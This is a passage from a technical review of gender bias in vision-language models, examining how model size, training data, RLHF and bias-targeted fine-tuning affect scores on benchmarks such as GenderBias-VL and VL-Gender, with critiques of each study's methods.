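Li, Po and colleagues (2025), in *AesBiasBench*, also found less bias in larger models. They asked models to judge 31,220 photographs on behalf of a viewer, and the prompt stated the viewer's gender, age or education. In one task, the models rated a photograph as positive, normal or negative, and in another they named the emotion it would evoke. To calculate a bias score, the researchers compared the answers for each group of viewers with the answers for all groups together. For example, if a model rates 60% of photographs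 positively for men and 50% for women, each group differs from the average by 5 points. They added up these differences over all answers and groups and scaled the result.

In InternVL2.5, the score fell with each increase in size from the 1B model to the 38B. This family also alternates between Qwen2.5 and InternLM2.5 backbones, but the score fell within each backbone series too, so the result is better evidence about size than the InternVL2 results from VL-Gender.

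It concerns a different situation, though, because the models read the viewer's gender in the prompt instead of perceiving it in a picture. The score also combines gender with age and education. Small models may also change their answers after almost any change to the prompt. A control prompt could state something irrelevant, such as the day of the week the viewer was born. If the small models' ratings changed just as much, their high scores would reflect instability rather than stereotypes.

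Qwen2.5-VL shows the opposite pattern on another kind of test. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) uses pictures that contradict what a model has learned and measures how often it still gives the answer it learned. The rate was 52.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 67.9% for the 72B version. It also rose from 59.0% for Pixtral-12B to 72.3% for the much larger Pixtral-Large. "Bias" here means relying on prior knowledge over the picture, and the test isn't about gender. Still, the results show that the same model family can look better or worse with size depending on the test. A larger model may more often decline to guess about a stranger, yet rely more on what it has learned when a picture is unusual.

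### What contrastive encoders add

Researchers have studied size more systematically in contrastive encoders such as CLIP, because hundreds are available and each takes little computation to test. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 of them, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. In one test, the encoders classified people in celebrity photographs as blonde or not blonde. Few of the blonde people are men, and an encoder that links blonde hair with women will make more errors on blonde men. Each encoder's score is its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of gender and hair colour.

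Across all 194 encoders, larger ones tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between size and this score. But larger encoders were often also trained on more data, and the amount of data had a slightly stronger correlation with the score, 0.57. To separate the two effects, Sarridis and colleagues formed 11 groups of encoders that differed in size but had the same model family, training data, image resolution and patch size. These groups gave 26 pairs to compare. The larger encoder did worse in 16 of them, and across all 26 it scored 0.56 points lower on average.

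The apparent benefit of size therefore disappeared when the other factors were held fixed. However, these results don't establish that increasing size does harm. The 26 comparisons overlap, because a group with four sizes contributes six of them. In a comparison of only the smallest and largest encoders in each group, the largest did worse in eight of the 11 groups. If size had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen about 23% of the time.

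Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a private collection, with OpenCLIP, which uses the public LAION collection. One of their tests measured how often an encoder matched portraits of men and women to descriptions related to crime. The skew is

skew = (higher rate − lower rate) / lower rate

so a skew of 1 means that one gender received such labels twice as often as the other. The table shows results for portraits from FairFace. The last two columns convert the skew into approximate percentage points, using the overall share of portraits with crime labels and assuming equal numbers of men and women.

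| Encoder and training pairs | Skew, smaller | Skew, larger | Gap in points, smaller | Gap in points, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 400 million | 1.19 | 0.23 | 6 | 3 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million | 0.45 | 2.18 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion | 1.07 | 2.65 | 3 | 3 |

Larger encoders show much less bias than smaller ones in CLIP and much more in OpenCLIP when bias is measured by skew. The increase for OpenCLIP nearly disappears when bias is measured in percentage points. The larger OpenCLIP encoders gave crime labels to only about 3% of portraits, and dividing by such a small rate turns a modest gap into a large skew. The larger encoders also divide images into smaller patches and process them at a higher resolution, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

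Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the source of the training data matters most. The table only partly supports this, because LAION is associated with less skew in the smaller encoder and more in the larger one. But Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a larger study, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They analysed 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that the training data predicts an encoder's bias.

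These results are only indirect evidence about models that write text. A contrastive encoder has no large language backbone and doesn't answer questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B contain the same 0.3B encoder, so a change in encoder size can't explain any difference between them. GenderBias-VL also found a weak correlation between the biases of vision-language models and those of their encoders. The matched groups are more useful as an example of how to run a comparison.

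### A design that would isolate size

To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train models for that purpose. They would start with language models of several sizes from one series, all trained on the same text and given the same later training. They would then use the same image encoder, type of connector, image data and training schedule for each, so that only the language model differed in size. A separate experiment could vary the encoder while keeping the language model fixed.

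Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two models with identical settings can end up with different bias scores. If the developer trains k models of each size, the standard error of the difference between two sizes is

s × √(2/k)

where s is the standard deviation between models of the same size. Suppose s is 0.5 points (an invented figure). With one model of each size, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the 1.06-point difference between the two LLaVA-1.5 models is only 1.5 standard errors. With four of each, the same difference would be three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The LLaVA-1.5 comparison rests on one released model of each size, and testing them on more pictures can't reveal how much another training run would have differed.

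One series of backbones might also be unusual. With two series, A and B, the average effect of size is

½ × [(A large − A small) + (B large − B small)]

The developer should report the difference for each series as well as the average. If bias rises with size in series A and falls in series B, the average may be close to zero even though size affects bias in both.

Scoring the models at several points in training would show where a difference begins. The developer can test the backbones on text versions of the questions before adding the image encoder, test again after training only the connector, and test once more after instruction tuning. If the larger model is already more biased in the text test, the image training probably didn't cause the difference. If the difference appears only after instruction tuning, the two models may have learned different things from the same examples.

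All the models need the same pictures and questions, and the same checks for option order, basic ability and abstention.

People who can't train their own models can compare released pairs of smaller and larger models that share a backbone series, an encoder and a training recipe. They should choose the pairs before seeing any bias scores and count each family as one result, even if the models answer thousands of questions. Five families are therefore a small sample. If size had no effect, the difference in bias between the smaller and larger models would still have the same direction in all five families one time in 16.

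## Comparing models before and after alignment training

Two models of the same size can differ because their developers trained them differently after joining the image encoder to the backbone. GenderBias-VL includes two open models from 2023 trained with human feedback, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V, and VL-Gender includes LLaVA-RLHF in two sizes. The developers of both models wanted them to invent fewer details about a picture and did not try to reduce gender bias, so any effect on it would be accidental.

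### How LLaVA-RLHF learned from human feedback

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, first used instruction tuning to train a model they called LLaVA-SFT+. It follows the design of the first LLaVA, with Vicuna 1.5 as the backbone. The training data were 98,000 of LLaVA's synthetic conversations and 122,000 examples from older human-labelled datasets, including 83,000 yes/no questions and 16,000 multiple-choice questions.

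They then sampled new answers from LLaVA-SFT+ for 10,000 conversations they had held back, and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare answers in pairs. The workers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the two tied on hallucinations. They also had instructions to value answers that admit uncertainty, but none about gender.

These choices trained a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Its loss is

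−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. Early reward models sometimes missed hallucinations, so Sun and colleagues also gave the reward model human-written captions of the picture or explanations of the correct answer.

In the last stage, the model answered 72,000 prompts and learned to increase

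reward − β × (divergence from LLaVA-SFT+)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. Long answers lost reward. So did wrong answers to the 22,000 prompts that were yes/no or multiple-choice questions. Bias tests use the same formats, so this training could change a model's handling of answer options, and with it the bias score, even if its associations with gender stayed the same.

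One published example pairs a picture showing only a parked motorcycle with a question about the gender of the person riding it. The first LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and LLaVA-SFT+ answered that the rider was a man. LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image didn't give enough information and warned against guessing gender from appearance, but it didn't point out that there was no rider.

### How RLHF-V learned from corrections

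In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected a model's answers instead of ranking them. The model, Muffin, combines the image encoder BEiT-3 with Vicuna 1.0 13B. Its answers to 1,400 prompts averaged 64 words, and the annotators rewrote between two and three passages in each. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The published categories don't include gender, although a correction to a description of a person could involve it.

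Yu and colleagues first tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures with short human answers. They then used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The loss is

−log σ(β × [log(p(corrected) / p₀(corrected)) − log(p(original) / p₀(original))])

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and p₀ is the probability from the fixed starting model. The loss falls as the corrected answer gains probability relative to the original one. Rewritten passages count five times as much as the rest. If annotators rewrote 10 words of a 64-word answer, those words would make up about 48% of its weight instead of 16%.

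On a set of 146 questions, people found invented details in 74.7% of Muffin's answers. The rate fell to 65.1% after instruction tuning on VQAv2, and to 55.5% after the preference training that produced RLHF-V. Half of the improvement therefore came from ordinary instruction tuning, but a reader who compared only Muffin with RLHF-V would attribute all of it to human feedback.

### The claim that RLHF raises gender bias

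Based on the difference between LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-RLHF, Xiao and colleagues conjecture that RLHF may add human preferences that increase bias. The table also includes RLHF-V. All figures except accuracy are in percentage points.

| GenderBias-VL result | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-RLHF | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall bias, picture and word change | 2.91 | 4.15 | 6.96 |
| Overall bias, only the picture changes | 2.55 | 3.01 | 10.46 |
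| Overall bias, only the word changes | 1.65 | 3.61 | 7.36 |
| Maximum bias, only the word changes | 14.6 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Average accuracy, picture and word change | 59.1% | 63.0% | 72.3% |
| Option-order gap, picture and word change | 81.1 | 71.2 | 15.1 |

LLaVA-RLHF has higher overall bias than LLaVA-1.5-13B in all three versions of the test. The difference is largest when only the word "male" or "female" changes, with LLaVA-RLHF scoring more than twice as high.

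LLaVA-RLHF shows more bias than LLaVA-1.5-13B, but its answers also depend less on the order of the options, which gives it more chance to show bias. If the option-order gap is the share of answers decided by position, the share not decided by position rises from 19% for LLaVA-1.5-13B to 29% for LLaVA-RLHF, an increase of 52%. Overall bias rises by only 43%, so the change in this share could account for the whole increase. The same calculation could also account for the increase when only the picture changes. When only the word changes, bias rises by a factor of 2.2 and the share not decided by position rises by a factor of 1.9, which leaves a small part of the increase unexplained.

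The models' similarity to their image encoder, CLIP, fits this explanation. Xiao and colleagues correlated each model's biases across job pairs with CLIP's and found values of 0.00 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.10 for the 13B version, 0.21 for LLaVA-RLHF and 0.41 for LLaVA-1.6-13B. Accuracy rises in the same order, so the more accurate models seem to respond more to the picture.

RLHF-V's score is harder to dismiss, because the model can do the task fairly well in either option order. When only the picture changes, its bias is 10.46 points, the highest of the 15 models. This is good evidence that RLHF-V associates gender with jobs, but it doesn't show where the associations came from, because RLHF-V has a different image encoder from LLaVA-1.5, an older version of Vicuna and different instruction data.

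### Opposite results at 7B and 13B

The VL-Gender results in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* don't show a consistent effect of RLHF, although one pair of models, taken alone, would suggest that it removes nearly all bias about skills. LLaVA-RLHF-7B had significant gender differences for 10% of skills (about two), the lowest share of the 22 models, while LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest, at 95% (about 20).

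At 13B, LLaVA-RLHF looks more biased than LLaVA-1.5. It had significant differences for 53% of occupations, while LLaVA-1.5-13B was below 40%. It was also among the most biased models on personality traits, at 90%. The evidence on traits is weaker because the two 13B models may differ by only one trait out of 20.

Sun and colleagues used the same preference data and 13B reward model for both sizes of LLaVA-RLHF. If the human preferences simply raised or lowered gender bias, it should have changed in the same direction at both sizes. Model size could change the effect of the training, but LLaVA-RLHF and LLaVA-1.5 also differ in other ways.

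The two 7B models also differ in their image encoders. LLaVA-RLHF-7B takes images at 256 by 256 pixels and LLaVA-1.5-7B at 336 by 336, so the RLHF model receives 42% fewer pixels. The lower resolution and the RLHF model's weak job recognition are unlikely to explain its low score on skills, because it still showed significant gender differences for most traits with the same photographs and answer options.

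The 13B models use the same encoder at the same resolution, but LLaVA-RLHF-13B put only about 70% of its probability on the permitted answer letters. Yu and colleagues observe that LLaVA-RLHF tends to add lengthy explanations to short answers, so much of the remaining 30% may have gone to words that begin a sentence. That lost probability is unlikely to explain the model's higher count of biased items, unless the model starts sentences more often for one gender.

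The caution in the motorcycle example, where the model declined to guess in its own words, does not seem to have carried over to these multiple-choice questions. Girrbach and colleagues group the two LLaVA-RLHF models with LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA, and in that group "unsure" was the most probable option only 9% of the time on average.

### The right model for comparison

LLaVA-RLHF started from LLaVA-SFT+, not LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-SFT+ has the same backbone, connector, image resolution and instruction data as LLaVA-RLHF at each size. RLHF-V's preference training started from Muffin after it had been tuned on VQAv2. GenderBias-VL and VL-Gender include none of these models, so neither can isolate the effect of human feedback.

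The substitute can be misleading, as results on hallucination show, because the apparent effect of the training depends on the model chosen as "before". In the human evaluation by Yu and colleagues, 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers contained invented details, compared with 61.0% for LLaVA-1.5. By the reasoning behind the gender claim, this would mean that RLHF made the model hallucinate more. But when Sun and colleagues compared the 7B LLaVA-RLHF with LLaVA-SFT+, it scored better on their hallucination test, at 2.1 against 1.8. The two evaluations used different judges, though, and LLaVA-RLHF did better than LLaVA-1.5 on an automatic test of invented objects.

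Sun and colleagues also report that adding the human-labelled examples to instruction tuning raised the 7B model's score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general ability, from 38.7 to 52.1. RLHF then lowered it slightly to 51.4. At 13B, RLHF raised the score from 57.5 to 60.1. Instruction data therefore affected MMBench scores much more than preference training did, and may well account for much of the difference in option-order gap between LLaVA-RLHF and LLaVA-1.5.

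A direct test would give GenderBias-VL to LLaVA-SFT+ and LLaVA-RLHF at both sizes and calculate, for each size,

effect of RLHF = bias(LLaVA-RLHF) − bias(LLaVA-SFT+)

The tester would need to report accuracy and the option-order gap for all four models, since RLHF may have changed these as well. Yu and colleagues also applied their corrections to the first LLaVA, which provides another possible pair of models to compare. If bias rose with both kinds of feedback, starting from different models, the claim about RLHF would be much better supported.

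### A before-and-after study on race

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of the missing starting model by doing the preference training themselves. They studied race, not gender, and trained only text models. Starting from Llama 3 8B, they compared three methods: DPO and ORPO, which learn directly from pairs of answers, and RLOO, which uses a reward model. The preferences came from a dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

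To measure hidden bias, they showed the model tweets in African American English and translations of the same tweets into Standard American English. The model then completed a description of the speaker. For each trait, such as "lazy", the association score is

average of log [p(trait | African American English) / p(trait | Standard American English)]

A score of zero means that the dialect makes no difference on average. Before training, Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. This pattern remained after all three methods, with longer training, and with two other sets of preference data. Bias changed more when it was measured by naming racial groups explicitly.

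After DPO, the average trait score rose by 0.175, which multiplies the ratio of probabilities by about 1.19. When instruction tuning came before DPO, the average rise was 0.053, or a factor of 1.05. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes biases harder to change. But it may make all of the model's answers harder to change, and a set of neutral questions would help test this.

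Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more post-training from Meta, showed a flatter pattern, but most traits had shifted towards Standard American English. More training had therefore changed the associations without making them neutral. The researchers' own method trained small added matrices and left the original weights unchanged, which makes a limited effect less surprising.

Barnhart and colleagues also tested a vision-language model, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, by putting photographs of Black or white people before text in Standard American English. The model linked very favourable and very unfavourable traits with white people, the reverse of its pattern when dialect in text alone indicated race. They did no preference training on this model, so the result compares two ways of indicating race and does not measure the effect of RLHF on a vision-language model. The text results show that training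 for general harmlessness can leave a particular association largely in place. A separate test is needed to find out whether the same holds for gender in pictures.

### Neutral answers and male guesses

For instruction tuning, the closest comparison of this kind is between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL-7B. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) makes this comparison as part of a study of what models do when a picture doesn't reveal gender.

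The researchers generated 60 pictures of faceless or obscured figures for each of 15 occupations, and a human reviewer removed any that showed signs of gender. They then asked four instruction-tuned models to describe what the person was doing. The two Qwen models and InternVL2.5-8B almost always avoided gendered words. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B avoided them less reliably and called 80% of the delivery drivers male.

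When asked for a one-word guess, the models usually answered "male", even for many jobs that mostly women do. The table shows the share of "male" answers.

| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
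| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

These defaults don't simply copy the labour market, since hairdressers came out as male about nine times in ten. The figures may look more masculine than the researchers intended, because a generated body without a face can still have broad shoulders or short hair. One person checking for visible gender markers might miss this.

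Marin-Llobet and colleagues also measured associations inside the models. At each layer, they converted the vector for an image patch into a form that they could compare with word vectors, and found its 20 nearest words in a list of gendered terms such as "mother" and "father". The score for the patch is

(number of female words − number of male words) / 20

and the score for a picture averages the 5% of patches with the strongest leaning. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the score leaned female in the middle layers and then fell sharply towards the last. For firefighters it leaned male throughout.

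The base version of Qwen2-VL-7B showed the same pattern, with a milder fall in the late layers. The researchers conclude that pretraining created the pattern and that alignment training amplified it. They describe the later training as both instruction tuning and RLHF, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. It also covers only one model, with 25 pictures per occupation, and uses only the model's internal scores. Since the researchers don't compare the answers of the base and tuned versions, the study doesn't show how much of the neutral language came from alignment training.

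A tester could compare a model before and after alignment training by giving both versions an unfinished sentence, such as "The person in the picture is a", and reading the probabilities of "man" and "woman" as the next word. This method suits base models, which often fail to follow instructions but can continue a sentence. An instruction-tuned model normally receives its prompt in a chat format, so the tester should test each version with and without that format. Otherwise a difference in format could look like an effect of training.

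### Changing the answer or the association

The internal scores matter for gender bias only if they affect what the model writes. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested this in the instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL by removing a "gender direction" from the image vectors at layer 16, near the middle of the network. The share of "female" guesses fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, and stayed at 0% for firefighters. Each occupation had only 20 pictures, so the drop for nurses represents seven pictures. In a separate test, adding a female direction changed male guesses to female ones, but adding a random vector of the same size did not.

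The middle layers therefore hold gender information that the model uses when it has to guess, even though its free descriptions are neutral. This supports the view that a model can learn to avoid gendered answers while keeping the association. The evidence that late layers suppress the female signal is weaker. A model generates its answer from the last text position and does not use the image vectors that leave the final layer, so the late drop in the female signal in those vectors may accompany the male guesses without causing them.

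The internal score also responds to cultural cues such as color. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink cut the male leaning by about half, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female leaning for nurses compared with blue ones. The researchers trace the late fall in the female signal to the image encoder, because the fall didn't appear when they gave the model only job names. This explanation conflicts with Xiao and colleagues' inference that the backbone causes most bias. But the scores come from image vectors as they pass through the backbone, so the experiment doesn't show that the encoder alone causes the fall.

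Yu and colleagues studied a similar kind of association, between scenes and objects, by measuring how often models invent an object typical of a scene, such as a person in a street. Across four kinds of scene, LLaVA-1.5 invented common objects in 21.8% of its answers overall and 31.0% when the picture showed the matching scene. For RLHF-V, the figures were 3.9% and 5.6%. Yu and colleagues conclude that their training reduces overgeneralisation, because the rate rose by 1.7 points for RLHF-V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5.

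In relative terms, however, both models' rates rise by about 43%. RLHF-V invents far fewer objects, but the scene seems to influence the objects it still invents as strongly as it does for LLaVA-1.5. This doesn't prove that the training left the association intact, because RLHF-V was trained from Muffin, not LLaVA-1.5. The same calculation for Muffin before and after training would be a better test.

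A tester can compare gender bias across prompt formats before and after a training stage. If the gap between men and women shrinks in free descriptions and in questions with an abstain option, but stays the same in forced choices, the training has probably changed when the model gives a definite answer rather than which answer it tends to give. If the gap shrinks in all three formats while accuracy holds, the training is more likely to have changed the association itself.

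### Fine-tuning against gender bias

Girrbach and colleagues also took the five models from their test of fairness instructions and trained them specifically to reduce bias. For each photograph and training question, the loss was

|p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|

They tried updating all the weights of the backbone and, as a gentler method, training small added matrices called LoRA adapters. They also tried pruning, which removes the parts of the backbone that matter most for this loss and least for general performance. The table shows the percentage of items with a significant gender difference, averaged over the five models.

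| | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Pruning 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | 86% | 38% | 56% | 54% |
| Skills | 48% | 18% | 22% | 40% |
| Occupations | 56% | 29% | 38% | 33% |
| MMBench | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| MME | 1,774 | 1,470 | 1,532 | 1,474 |
| MMMU | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| SEED-Bench-2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Full fine-tuning reduced the number of biased items more than LoRA did, but it also lowered performance more on three of the four general tests. Pruning damaged general performance more than LoRA did and left more bias in skills. Girrbach and colleagues recommend LoRA for a cautious correction and full fine-tuning where reducing bias matters more than general performance.

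The loss reaches zero only when "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 50%, which leaves nothing for "unsure", the answer that the photographs justify. Girrbach and colleagues chose this target because models seldom gave "unsure" much probability, and because lowering the probability of both "yes" and "no" might teach a model to ignore the instructions. In their examples, the fine-tuned model spread its probability almost evenly over all three options, probably because the letter for each option changed from prompt to prompt. Such a model treats men and women alike, but its answer is close to a random letter. Spreading probability over the letters could also explain some of the drop in its score on MMBench, which is a multiple-choice test.

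The averages hide large differences between models. Fine-tuning removed about half of the biased traits and nearly all of the biased skills and occupations in InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five models. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased, it increased the number of biased items, and full fine-tuning increased it more than LoRA. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the training was too aggressive for a model with little bias.

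Another possible explanation is that the way VL-Gender counts items can give a model a worse score even when its bias shrinks. LLaVA-1.5-13B's strong preference for certain answer positions adds noise to its probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its gap on one item is 2 points before training, with a standard deviation of 40 points. With 2,500 photographs of each gender, t is about 1.8 and the item doesn't count as biased. If training halves the gap to 1 point and cuts the standard deviation to 5, t rises to 7.1 and the item counts as biased.

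A loss that compares the two pictures of a counterfactual pair would address gender more directly:

|p(yes | man) − p(yes | woman)| + |p(unsure | man) − p(unsure | woman)|

The training objective would let the model answer "unsure" and would penalise only a difference between its answers about the two people. A model could meet this objective by giving everyone the same answer, so the training would also need ordinary questions with known answers. GenderBias-VL would be a useful independent test because it uses different pictures and makes the model choose between two jobs, with no option to abstain. If the gap also fell on that test, and the model still recognised the jobs in either option order, the developer would have evidence that the training reduced bias on more than one kind of question.
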